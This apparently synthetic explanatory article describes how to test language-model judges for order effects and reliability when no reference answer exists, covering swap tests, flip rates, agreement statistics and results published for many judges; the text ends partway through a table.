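# Testing language-model judges for order effects and reliability when there is no reference answer

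## What a language-model judge does and what it lacks without a reference answer

A language-model judge is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, prompted to grade or compare texts, usually the outputs of other language models. Developers use judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. Judges rank models and pick the best of several candidate answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) notes that they also supply the reward signal for training new models.

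Researchers quickly adopted language-model judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 used model judges, but 46% did in 2025. By then, human evaluation had fallen to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against human ratings, so many published scores depend on a judge that was not checked this way.

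A language model judging arithmetic can compare each answer with the correct number, but one judging advice has no reference answer and must rely on the question, the answer and whatever it learned in training.

### One prompt, four forms

Setting up a judge takes no special software. Somebody writes a prompt, pastes in the text and collects the reply:

> Below are a news article and a summary of it. Rate how well the summary covers the article's main points, from 1 (badly) to 5 (very well). Reply with the number only.

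This is pointwise judging, one answer at a time. Small changes to the wording produce the other common forms.

| Form | Instruction | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | As above | 4 |
| Pairwise | "Below are a news article and two summaries, A and B. Which covers the main points better? Reply A, B or tie." | B |
| Listwise | "Below are a news article and five summaries, numbered 1 to 5. Rank them from best to worst." | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 |
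| Rubric, with score descriptions | The pointwise prompt, plus: "5: every main point is there. 3: one main point is missing. 1: the summary misses the subject of the article." | 3 |
| Rubric, with separate criteria | "Does the summary name the court? Does it give the ruling? Answer yes or no to each." | yes, no |

A rubric is a written list of criteria or score descriptions. It can be used with any of the other forms, including a pairwise prompt.

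The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging depends partly on how many verdicts each requires. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Comparing 6 models on one question takes 15 pairwise verdicts or 6 pointwise ones, and comparing 30 models takes 435 or 30. But a pointwise judge may give two slightly different answers the same score, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences when someone replaces the judge with a newer model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that yes-or-no criteria have the advantage of avoiding both side-by-side comparison and a numerical scale. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, observe that a list of described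 scores is in effect a multiple-choice question, so the order of the options can matter even when the judge sees only one answer.

Prompts used in practice tend to be longer than the one above. In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict and to ignore the order and length of the answers. With this prompt, all three judges they tested still tended to prefer the answer shown first.

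### Reference answers, and why many tasks have none

A reference answer is a text that people treat as correct, typically because a person wrote or checked it. Reference-based evaluation compares an output with such a text; reference-free evaluation uses only the task and the output. The reference answer to "What is 17 × 24?" is 408, but a request for a summary, advice or a story may have dozens of good answers with hardly a sentence in common. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) list the practical obstacles to using references: people have to write and verify them, many tasks need several per item because no single phrasing is best, and a few poor references make the evaluation poor. They single out dialogue as a task for which creating any references is not simple.

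A judge without a reference answer can still have something to check against. When it grades a summary, for example, it can look for claims that the source article does not support. A story has no such source and has to contain new material, so comparing it with the input is not a suitable measure of how good that material is, as Ito and colleagues note.

Before 2023, the standard automatic methods counted the words an output shared with a reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one or more reference summaries. Both take little computation and give the same score every time, but they can score a wrong output above a correct one. If the reference is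 "The court blocked the merger," the output "The court approved the merger" shares four words out of five despite meaning the opposite, while "Judges stopped the takeover" means the same as the reference and shares only "the".

Even without a reference summary, a language-model judge can agree with human ratings of individual summaries more closely than word-overlap scores do. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with human ratings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Three versions of ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference, averaged between 0.17 and 0.21, while a GPT-4 judge with no reference reached 0.51. ROUGE does better at the coarser task of ranking whole summarization systems. Using eleven references per article and a somewhat different measure of rank agreement, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues,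 2020) found that ROUGE's correlation with human ratings was as high as 0.71 for factual consistency, but no higher than 0.31 for coherence.

Reference answers can be poor. Fabbri and colleagues also had experts rate the reference summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. The references scored 3.26 for coherence, while the first three sentences of the article scored 4.16. Many of the references were bullet points that someone had run together, and some included click-bait for other stories.

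When capable chat models arrived, they offered an obvious way to judge text without references, and the two 2023 papers by Liu and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues did much to define the practice. Older metrics remained common. Yang and colleagues found some automatic metric in about 95% of papers throughout the period, with BLEU and ROUGE still among the main ones, typically alongside newer measures.

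How much a judge loses without a reference depends on the task. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, ran eight judge configurations with and without reference material. Average accuracy rose from 0.549 to 0.817 with the reference when the task was to decide whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right final answer. It rose only from 0.418 to 0.421 on realistic research reports, where the reference is one good report among many possible ones. They did not run this comparison for creative writing because no appropriate references existed.

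### One reply is one draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. When a pairwise judge replies with only a verdict, the useful probabilities are those of the possible verdicts. They might be 0.60 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for a tie, but the reply shows only "A".

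Temperature is the setting that controls the pick. If p(v) is the model's own probability for verdict v, the software at temperature T draws from

q(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(w)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible verdicts w. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and four replies in ten will be something other than A. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared and rescaled, which turns 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches 0 the most probable verdict takes everything. Temperature 0 therefore gives steadier verdicts, but it does not make the judge any surer: a judge at 0.60 and a judge at 0.99 both reply "A" every time.

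In practice, judges don't always repeat their own verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

When the prompt asks for an explanation first, the software also draws the explanation token by token, and the verdict depends on which explanation it drew. By the time the judge reaches its verdict, the probability of "A" may be close to 1, even though another run with a different opening sentence would have ended just as firmly in "B". In such a case, the probability of the verdict token understates the uncertainty, which only repeated runs can reveal.

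Repeated runs are often the only option. Norman and colleagues tested judges from nine providers and found that most providers did not expose token probabilities. Liu and colleagues had the same problem earlier with GPT-4, so they estimated the probabilities from 20 replies at temperature 1 before averaging the scores. Twenty replies give a rough estimate. If the true probability of A is 0.60, the share of A's among them has a standard error of about 0.11.

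### Noise, bias and validity

A bathroom scale can go wrong in several ways. If someone steps on it three times and reads 70.2, 69.8 and 70.1 kg, the differences are random variation, and averaging more readings reduces their effect. If the needle rests at 2 kg when the scale is empty, every reading is 2 kg too high. This is systematic bias, and averaging doesn't remove it. If the owner then resets the needle and uses the scale to track her fitness, the readings are steady and correct as weights but have poor validity as a measure of fitness, because muscle weighs something too.

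A judge can fail in several ways. It may choose answer A on one run and answer B on the next. It may favour whichever answer comes first, an error that repeats when the same prompt is rerun but shows up when the answers are swapped. Or it may give the same verdict on every run and in either order, but with verdicts that depend on how confident an answer sounds when the evaluator wanted to know whether it was true.

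*Validity* has a more exact meaning in measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how to turn abstract concepts into numbers. *LLJ Cards* (2026) applies this meaning to model judges. The evaluator first defines the concept specifically, and the measurement is valid if the judge's scores can be meaningfully interpreted in terms of that definition. An evaluator who asks a judge to score "quality" without defining it has no definition to validate the scores against.

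*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests this idea in two ways. A verdict should stay the same after an edit that alters only a text's style, and it should change after a small edit that alters the property being judged. Human annotators determined which way each edit should move the verdict. Across four subject areas, the seven judges scored 0.945 on the first test and only 0.319 on the second, so a consistency check alone would have passed them. They mostly detected edits that made a claim cover more cases, such as changing "some patients" to "all patients", but largely missed edits that made a claim more certain, such as changing "may help" to "helps".

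### Test sets with known labels

Checking whether a judge is right requires external labels withheld from the judge. Four labeled datasets come up often in this field, and their labels mean different things.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better.

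JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error: 154 pairs on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept those it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Since the same model wrote both answers in a pair, their style is little help in telling which is correct. This method may also make the set unusually hard for GPT-4o itself.

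Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* to test reward models, which are trained to score answers, but researchers now also run judges on it. It has 2,985 prompts covering ordinary chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, so random guessing scores 50% on average. The criterion for the chosen answer depends on the category. In the coding pairs it is the version without the bug, and in some of the safety pairs it is a refusal.

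For the SummEval dataset, sixteen models each summarised 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated, so a judge that matches one group may well not match the other.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to compare a judge with such labels is to count how often they agree. The trouble is that two raters who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

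κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a judge and a human each compare 200 pairs of answers. Each picks A for 100 pairs, and they agree on 170, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for both picking A plus 0.5 × 0.5 for both picking B, or 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If the task is instead to mark single answers right or wrong, and both raters mark 90% of them right, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same observed agreement of 0.85 then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

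Zheng and colleagues found that on the opening questions of MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. They put agreement between two random judges at 50%, which gives kappas of 0.70 and 0.62. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with the experts on the same questions drops to 66% against a random baseline of 33%, for a kappa of about 0.49. Reporting only the 85% figure leaves out the harder cases.

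Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance agreement to more than two raters and to ordered scales, where scores of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. The three SummEval experts had an alpha of 0.41 after their first round of scoring and 0.71 after a second, in which they revisited their largest disagreements. They could see each other's scores in the second round, so some of the gain may have come from deference.

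## Running a swap test on a pairwise judge

In a swap test, a judge compares the same two answers twice, once in each order. If the verdict depends only on quality, the same answer wins both times. The test requires one extra call per pair, but no reference answer or human labels.

### Procedure

1. **Fix the judge.** Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define a judge as a whole configuration: model version, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, the code that reads the verdict and the serving software. Changing any of these makes a new judge, and the old test results no longer cover it.
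2. **Choose the pairs.** They should resemble the comparisons the judge will face, close ones included. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) checked for position bias on answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and concedes that a steady preference for the stronger one could have masked a position effect. Its suggested remedy is to swap a handful of near-tied pairs, which is much cheaper than swapping a whole benchmark.
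3. **Judge each pair in both orders.** Use a fresh conversation each time and change nothing but the order. The labels A and B stay with the places: whichever answer comes first is "A".
4. **Translate the verdicts back to the answers.** Call the answers X and Y. When X comes first, the reply "A" is a vote for X; when Y comes first, the same reply is a vote for Y. A judge that replies "A" both times looks steady in the raw log but has chosen two different winners.
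5. **Tabulate, and count unreadable replies separately.** Usami and colleagues set aside any judge that produces more than 1% of them.

A judge can score high on consistency even if it fails to give a usable verdict on most prompts. In *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), Gemini-1.5-flash failed to give a usable verdict on 96% of the prompts in a software-development benchmark. On the rest, it chose the same answer in both orders 92% of the time, the highest rate among the fifteen judges. Shi and colleagues marked the result as invalid, but a table showing only consistency scores would have ranked this judge first.

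Some evaluators randomize the order of each pair and judge it once. Norman and colleagues did this with RewardBench, so that the correct answer was equally likely to come first or second. Randomizing stops a position preference from systematically helping one side, and evaluators can still estimate how often the first answer wins. But they can't tell which verdicts would have changed if the order had been reversed, because they judge each pair in only one order.

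### The table of outcomes

If the judge must choose a winner, two replies give four possible outcomes. A tie option adds five more.

| Reply with X first | Reply with Y first | Winners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | X, X | Consistent |
| B | A | Y, Y | Consistent |
| A | A | X, Y | Flip: first place twice |
| B | B | Y, X | Flip: second place twice |
| tie | tie | tie, tie | Consistent (tie option only) |
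| A | tie | X, tie | One-sided tie, towards first place |
| tie | A | tie, Y | One-sided tie, towards first place |
| B | tie | Y, tie | One-sided tie, towards second place |
| tie | B | tie, X | One-sided tie, towards second place |

Researchers disagree about how to count the last four rows. Shi and colleagues count them as full inconsistencies and assign each a direction. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, says a stable judge should reverse its A and B replies after the swap and keep its ties, so a tie in only one order counts as an error. Usami and colleagues report these rows separately.

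Counting one-sided ties as flips can greatly change a judge's flip rate. Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist of requirements in different words, so a tie was the right verdict. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, chose the same position in both orders on 5 pairs, chose the same answer in both orders on none, and declared a tie in only one order on 21. Its flip rate is 8% if only full flips count and 43% if one-sided ties count too. The safest course is to publish the counts for all nine rows so that readers can combine them.

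Removing the tie option simplifies the table but loses information. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that forced choices cannot reveal how often a judge would have called a tie. Suppose a judge picks X 60% of the time when it has to choose. With a tie option, it might pick X 60% of the time and the other answer 40%, or it might pick X 30% of the time, the other answer 20%, and call a tie the remaining 50%. Both cases produce the same forced-choice data.

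### The 2023 demonstration

The experiment that made swap tests standard practice used only 80 questions. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot of the time, with answers from ChatGPT and from Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT were the judges. Each judge scored both answers in a pair from 1 to 10 in a single reply, and the answer with the higher score won. The prompt told the judge to make sure the order of the answers did not affect its judgment.

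| Judge | Vicuna-13B against | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna looked far worse than ChatGPT when its answers came first and far better when they came second. GPT-4 had the opposite bias as a judge and tended to favor the answer shown first.

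Unlike the conflict rates, the win rates show whether a judge favours one position overall. When ChatGPT compared Vicuna with Alpaca, moving Vicuna from first to second raised its wins from 30 to 72. That gain of 42 equals the number of conflicts, so every conflict favoured the second position. GPT-4 had 4 conflicts on the same pairs, but Vicuna won 74 questions in each order, so it gained as many wins from the swap as it lost.

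Conflicts were far more common between answers of similar quality. When Wang and colleagues sorted the GPT-4 comparisons by the gap between the two scores, the order often decided the winner if the gap was 1 point or less, while verdicts with a gap of 3 or more were relatively stable. They then tested corrections, including averaging the scores from both orders.

### Flip rate, net bias and the other measures

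When the judge must choose a winner, let f be the share of pairs where it picks the response shown first in both runs, and s the share where it picks the response shown second in both runs. In the remaining share, 1 − f − s, the judge is consistent, picking the same response in both orders.

The **flip rate**, which Wang and colleagues call the conflict rate, is F = f + s. Shi and colleagues use **position consistency**, which is 1 − F.

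**Net position bias** is the distance between one half and the share of all verdicts that go to the first place, over both orders. A consistent pair always gives one verdict to each place, because the winning answer is first in one order and second in the other. A first-place flip gives two verdicts to the first place, and a second-place flip gives none. The share for the first place is therefore

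((1 − f − s) + 2f) / 2 = 1/2 + (f − s)/2

and the net bias is b = (f − s)/2. Norman and colleagues report its absolute value. Keeping the sign costs nothing and shows which way the judge leans.

**Repetition stability** concerns identical prompts rather than swapped ones. Shi and colleagues run each prompt several times, take the share of runs that gave the most common reply, and average this over all prompts:

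RS = (1/N) Σⱼ (largest count for prompt j) / (number of runs of prompt j)

If the replies to one prompt are A, A and B, that prompt scores 2/3.

**Preference fairness**, also from Shi and colleagues, looks more complicated. Its raw form multiplies the share of second-place flips among all pairs by their share among flips, and subtracts the same product for first-place flips:

PF = s × s/(f + s) − f × f/(f + s)

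The numerator is s² − f², which factors into (s − f)(s + f), and the second factor cancels:

PF = s − f

So the raw score is second-place flips minus first-place flips, and under forced choice it equals −2b. Shi and colleagues rescale it to run from −1, when every pair flips towards the first place, to 1, when every pair flips towards the second. Here the inputs are shares of all pairs, so the score already has that range and rescaling doesn't change it. A reader who has f and s learns nothing more from the score, although Shi and colleagues designed it to combine the strengths of two older measures.

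Since the difference between f and s cannot exceed their sum, |b| ≤ F/2, with equality only when all the flips favor the same position. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight judges on 4,656 swapped comparisons. The verdict reversed on 55.4% of them, which limits the net bias to 0.277. The answer shown first won 77.8% of the time, for a net bias of 0.278. Ties, about 3% of verdicts, make the arithmetic slightly inexact, but almost all of the reversals must have favored the answer shown first.

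The bound also helps to catch inconsistent measurements. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report a flip rate of 0.077 and a position bias of 0.057 for Llama 3.3 70B, but with forced choice that flip rate would allow a bias of at most 0.039. They measured the two in separate protocols, which may fully explain the discrepancy, but ties could also cause it. If a judge with no position preference calls a tie on 10% of pairs, the response shown first wins only 45% of verdicts, which looks like a bias of 0.05 when compared with 50%. Counting each tie as half a win for each position avoids this problem.

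### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders under forced choice. It picks the same answer both times on 70 pairs, whichever answer is shown first on 24, and whichever is shown second on 6.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (24 + 6) / 100 | 0.30 |
| Position consistency | 70 / 100 | 0.70 |
| Share for first place | (70 + 2 × 24) / 200 | 0.59 |
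| Net position bias | 0.59 − 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Preference fairness | 0.06 − 0.24 | −0.18 |

A net bias of 0.09 sounds mild next to a flip rate of 0.30. Both describe the same 30 pairs.

The exact form of McNemar's test checks whether luck could plausibly explain a lean of this size. The test compares two yes-or-no results on the same items, using only the items where they differ. Here those are the 30 inconsistent pairs, since the 70 consistent pairs don't show which way the judge leans. If the judge had no overall preference for either place, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction, would be about 0.001.

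Two verdicts on the same pair are not independent, so it is wrong to test the 200 verdicts as if they were 200 independent coin tosses. This common shortcut gives a p-value of about 0.01 for 118 verdicts in favor of the first position, nearly ten times the correct value. Because of this dependence, Usami and colleagues use the task as their sampling unit and never count the reversed presentation as a new observation.

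The test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with five or fewer flips, because even five that all go the same way give a p-value of 0.06. The 4 conflicts that GPT-4 produced between Vicuna and Alpaca were therefore too few to show a direction. The estimates are also rough with 100 pairs. The 95% interval around a flip rate of 0.30 runs from about 0.21 to 0.39, and the one around the net bias runs from about 0.04 to 0.14.

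### Flips that have nothing to do with position

Imagine a judge that pays no attention to order and picks the better answer 90% of the time, independently on each call. The verdicts differ when one call is right and the other wrong, which can happen in two ways:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

This judge flips on 18% of pairs even though it has no position bias. In general, if such a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p, it flips on 2p(1 − p) of pairs. The rate is 32% at p = 0.8 and peaks at 50% when p = 0.5, where the judge is guessing.

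Awuni and colleagues use that maximum as a test. Random variation of this kind cannot push the flip rate above 50%, even if p differs from pair to pair, so a higher rate means that the order itself matters. Their Gemma 2 judge had a flip rate of 78.8%, far above the limit. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were below it, at 47.3% and 42.1%, and the flip rate alone was not enough to tell whether their flips came from random variation or a milder position effect.

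If a judge ignores content and picks the answer shown first with probability q, its flip rate is q² + (1 − q)². Gemma 2's flip rate implies a q of about 0.88. The formula may be too simple for other judges. It gives a q of 0.63 for Yi 1.5, which would then pick the answer shown second both times on about 14% of pairs, but hardly any flips across the panel were toward the answer shown second. Perhaps Yi judged some pairs on their content and defaulted to the answer shown first on the rest.

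In the worked example, a judge with p of about 0.82 and no position bias would also have flipped on 30% of pairs. But it would be very unlikely to produce the 24 to 6 split, because random flips favor each position with the same probability, p(1 − p), and should split about 15 to 15.

An even split does not rule out an order effect. A judge might favor the first answer on coding questions and the second on writing questions, and the two biases would cancel out.

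### Repeating each order

To separate the two causes, the evaluator also has to run the same prompt more than once. For example, two judges might each flip on 18% of pairs. One is the judge above, which is right 90% of the time in either order. The other always gives the same reply to the same prompt, judges 82% of pairs on their content and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 18%. If the evaluator reruns the original prompt without swapping the answers, the first judge changes its verdict on 18% of pairs and the second never does.

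Most real judges fall somewhere between these. Let p₁ be the probability that X wins when it comes first, and p₂ the probability that X wins when it comes second. Two runs in the same order disagree, on average over the two orders, with probability

W = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

while two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability

B = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

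B − W = (p₁ − p₂)²

The excess is zero when order makes no difference and positive when it does, whichever position the judge favors. Opposite effects on different pairs therefore add up instead of cancelling.

Because of the square, a large order effect can also be hard to detect when the judge is noisy. If X wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, order changes its win rate by 30 percentage points. But the judge's verdict changes on 33% of repeats and 42% of swaps, a difference of only 9 points.

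Norman and colleagues ran each order three to five times, with caching turned off so that the provider could not return a stored reply. Measuring variation in both orders takes at least two runs of each, and a sample of the pairs may be enough. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical requests to JEV, a model that returns a probability with each choice, and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so the 1.4% that changed on replay explains only a small part of the order effect. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) makes the same comparison for changes to the judging setup in general, subtracting the disagreement between identical runs from the disagreement after each change.

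*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares order effects with random variation in ten models, using a classification task rather than pairwise judging. Each model rated the sentiment of 200 film reviews on a five-point scale, and the swap reversed the order of the labels. At temperature 0.7, the researchers ran one prompt twice and compared the changes with those from reversing the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed its rating on a repeat but changed 10.5% of its ratings on a reversal. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 13.0% on a repeat and 14.5% on a reversal, a difference that could easily be chance. Reversals caused significantly more changes than repeats in six of the ten models. With greedy decoding, the equivalent of temperature 0, all ten changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of their ratings on a reversal, so the researchers conclude that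 random variation hid the effect in the other four.

Repetition stability (RS) measures the same random variation, but even an unreliable judge can score high on it. With three runs and two options, a judge that chooses by coin toss scores 0.75 on average, because at least two of the three choices always match. In that setup, the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree is 2(1 − RS). Shi and colleagues take values above 0.85 as evidence that the position bias they observed was not random, but at 0.85 two such runs disagree 30% of the time, as often as the judge in the worked example flips. Their conclusion is better supported for judges with higher RS. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had an RS of 0.97, which implies disagreement on about 6% of repeats, and it flipped on 18% of pairs.

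A judge can give stable verdicts when a test is repeated and still have a strong position bias. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and the largest position bias of the 21 judges.

### Identical answers

Another way to isolate the effect of position is to show the judge the same text twice, so that the two answers don't differ in quality. If the judge must choose one, the share of verdicts for the first position measures its position preference. If the judge can declare a tie, any verdict other than a tie is an error.

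A judge that calls identical texts a tie can still favor one position. Usami and colleagues gave three open-weight judges 40 pairs of identical texts, and all three called a tie every time. But on 60 pairs with different wording and equal quality, one of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the same position in both orders 58 times. It may have called the identical texts ties only because it detected that they were copies. Pairs with different wording are the more useful test, but someone first has to establish that the answers are equally good.

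### Estimating quality and position together

Counting flips doesn't distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one. A statistical model fitted to the same verdicts can estimate both the quality difference between the two answers in each pair and the judge's preference for one position.

Chess players faced this problem long before language models, since White moves first and has an advantage. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each competitor a strength π and makes the odds of i beating j equal to πᵢ/πⱼ. As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* recounts, Davidson and Beaver added an order effect in 1977 by multiplying the strength of whoever goes first by a constant γ:

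P(i beats j, with i first) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

BayesJudge applies the same idea to swapped verdicts and adds ties. For each pair, θ is the quality advantage of X over Y and τ is the tendency towards a tie. Each judge has one position bias β, positive if it favours the first place. Let o be +1 when X comes first and −1 when Y does. The probabilities of the three verdicts are proportional to

- X wins: exp(θ + oβ)
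- tie: exp(τ)
- Y wins: exp(−θ − oβ)

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of β but does not change θ. The swap likelihood of a pair is the product of the probabilities of the two observed verdicts, one from each order. BayesJudge fits θ, τ and β to make the observed verdicts likely. It can also use human labels for the same pairs, with a separate error pattern for each rater.

The logarithm of the odds of X against Y is 2θ + 2β when X comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Writing these as L₁ and L₂,

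θ = (L₁ + L₂)/4 and β = (L₁ − L₂)/4

The judge in this example chooses X 90% of the time when X comes first and 60% when X comes second. The odds are 9 and 1.5, so L₁ is 2.20 and L₂ is 0.41, which gives θ = 0.65 and β = 0.45. Without the position effect, the judge would choose X about 79% of the time. Between two equally good answers, it would choose the one shown first 71% of the time.

Testing a single order gives only L₁, and therefore only the sum of θ and β. If a judge always sees X first and chooses it 90% of the time, that rate may reflect a much better answer or a strong bias toward the first position, and more data in that order cannot distinguish between the two.

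The model also explains why flip rates depend so much on the choice of pairs. With the bias β fixed at 0.45, the judge flips on 59% of pairs when the two answers are equally good, but on 5% when θ is 2, a large difference in quality. GPT-4 showed a similar contrast in 2023 between close and unequal opponents. Flip rates from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues tested BayesJudge on artificial data with known answers. It estimated β at 0.01 for a judge with no bias. For a judge with a true β of 2.0, it estimated 1.40, which has the right sign but is 30% too small. They then ran three real judges at temperature 0 on pairs of SummEval summaries, with ties allowed.

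| Judge | First place twice | Second place twice | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 |

All three judges tended to favour the second place. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position, because the plausible range for its β includes zero. But the simpler test on inconsistent pairs suggests that position does affect it, since a split at least as uneven as the observed 68 to 38 would have a probability of about 0.005 if neither place had an advantage. The effect is probably real but small, and it is worth running both analyses.

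Giving each judge a single β assumes that its order preference is the same in every comparison. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) argues against the equivalent assumption in chess, where stronger players may make better use of the white pieces. For language-model judges, the direction of the bias can change with the question. JEV flipped at almost the same rate in both studies, but it leaned towards the second place by 0.036 on the probability scale in one and had almost no lean (0.003) in the other. An evaluator using a judge on several kinds of task should estimate β separately for each kind.

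## How large order effects are and what they depend on

Published flip rates for language-model judges run from about 2% to about 90%. Much of that variation comes from the choice of judge, but a single judge's flip rate can also vary across most of that range depending on the task.

### Fifteen judges on 22 tasks

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges released by the end of 2024 and collected more than 150,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, each judge compared the answers of 30 chatbots with those of Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a software-development benchmark that they split into 14 tasks, each judge compared the solutions of ten models with human solutions. Each judge saw 2,400 pairs from MT-Bench and 1,120 from DevBench, in both orders. The table shows six of these judges, plus Llama-4-Scout from a supplementary run. The "lean" is Shi and colleagues' preference fairness score, which is positive when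 a judge tended to favor the answer shown second.

| Judge | MT-Bench: same answer in both orders | MT-Bench: lean | DevBench: same answer in both orders | DevBench: lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | +0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 82% | +0.01 | 76% | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 76% | −0.04 | 84% | −0.07 |
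| Claude-3-Haiku | 57% | +0.18 | 23% | +0.75 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 79% | +0.05 | 12% | +0.88 |

GPT-4o chose a different answer on 24% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was swapped, and in about three quarters of those cases it chose whichever answer was shown first. These flips were not random, since GPT-4o gave the same reply almost every time when Shi and colleagues ran a sample of the prompts three times at temperature 1.

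A judge's order bias can differ between benchmarks. Llama-4-Scout looked like an ordinary judge on MT-Bench, and on DevBench it was just as repeatable, but there it picked whichever solution came second on nearly nine pairs out of ten. Testing it only on MT-Bench would not have revealed this bias. GPT-4 showed almost no order bias on MT-Bench but favored the solution shown first on DevBench.

Some of the difference between the two benchmarks may arise because only one allowed ties, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of which one. Shi and colleagues count a tie in only one order as an inconsistency, so a tie option can lower a judge's consistency.

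### Judges of spring 2026

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, all at temperature 0. They turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a budget of 128 reasoning tokens and GPT-oss 120B had no limit. They report flip rates for 17 of the judges, on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench and the 350 pairs of JudgeBench.

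| Judge | Released | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.041 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
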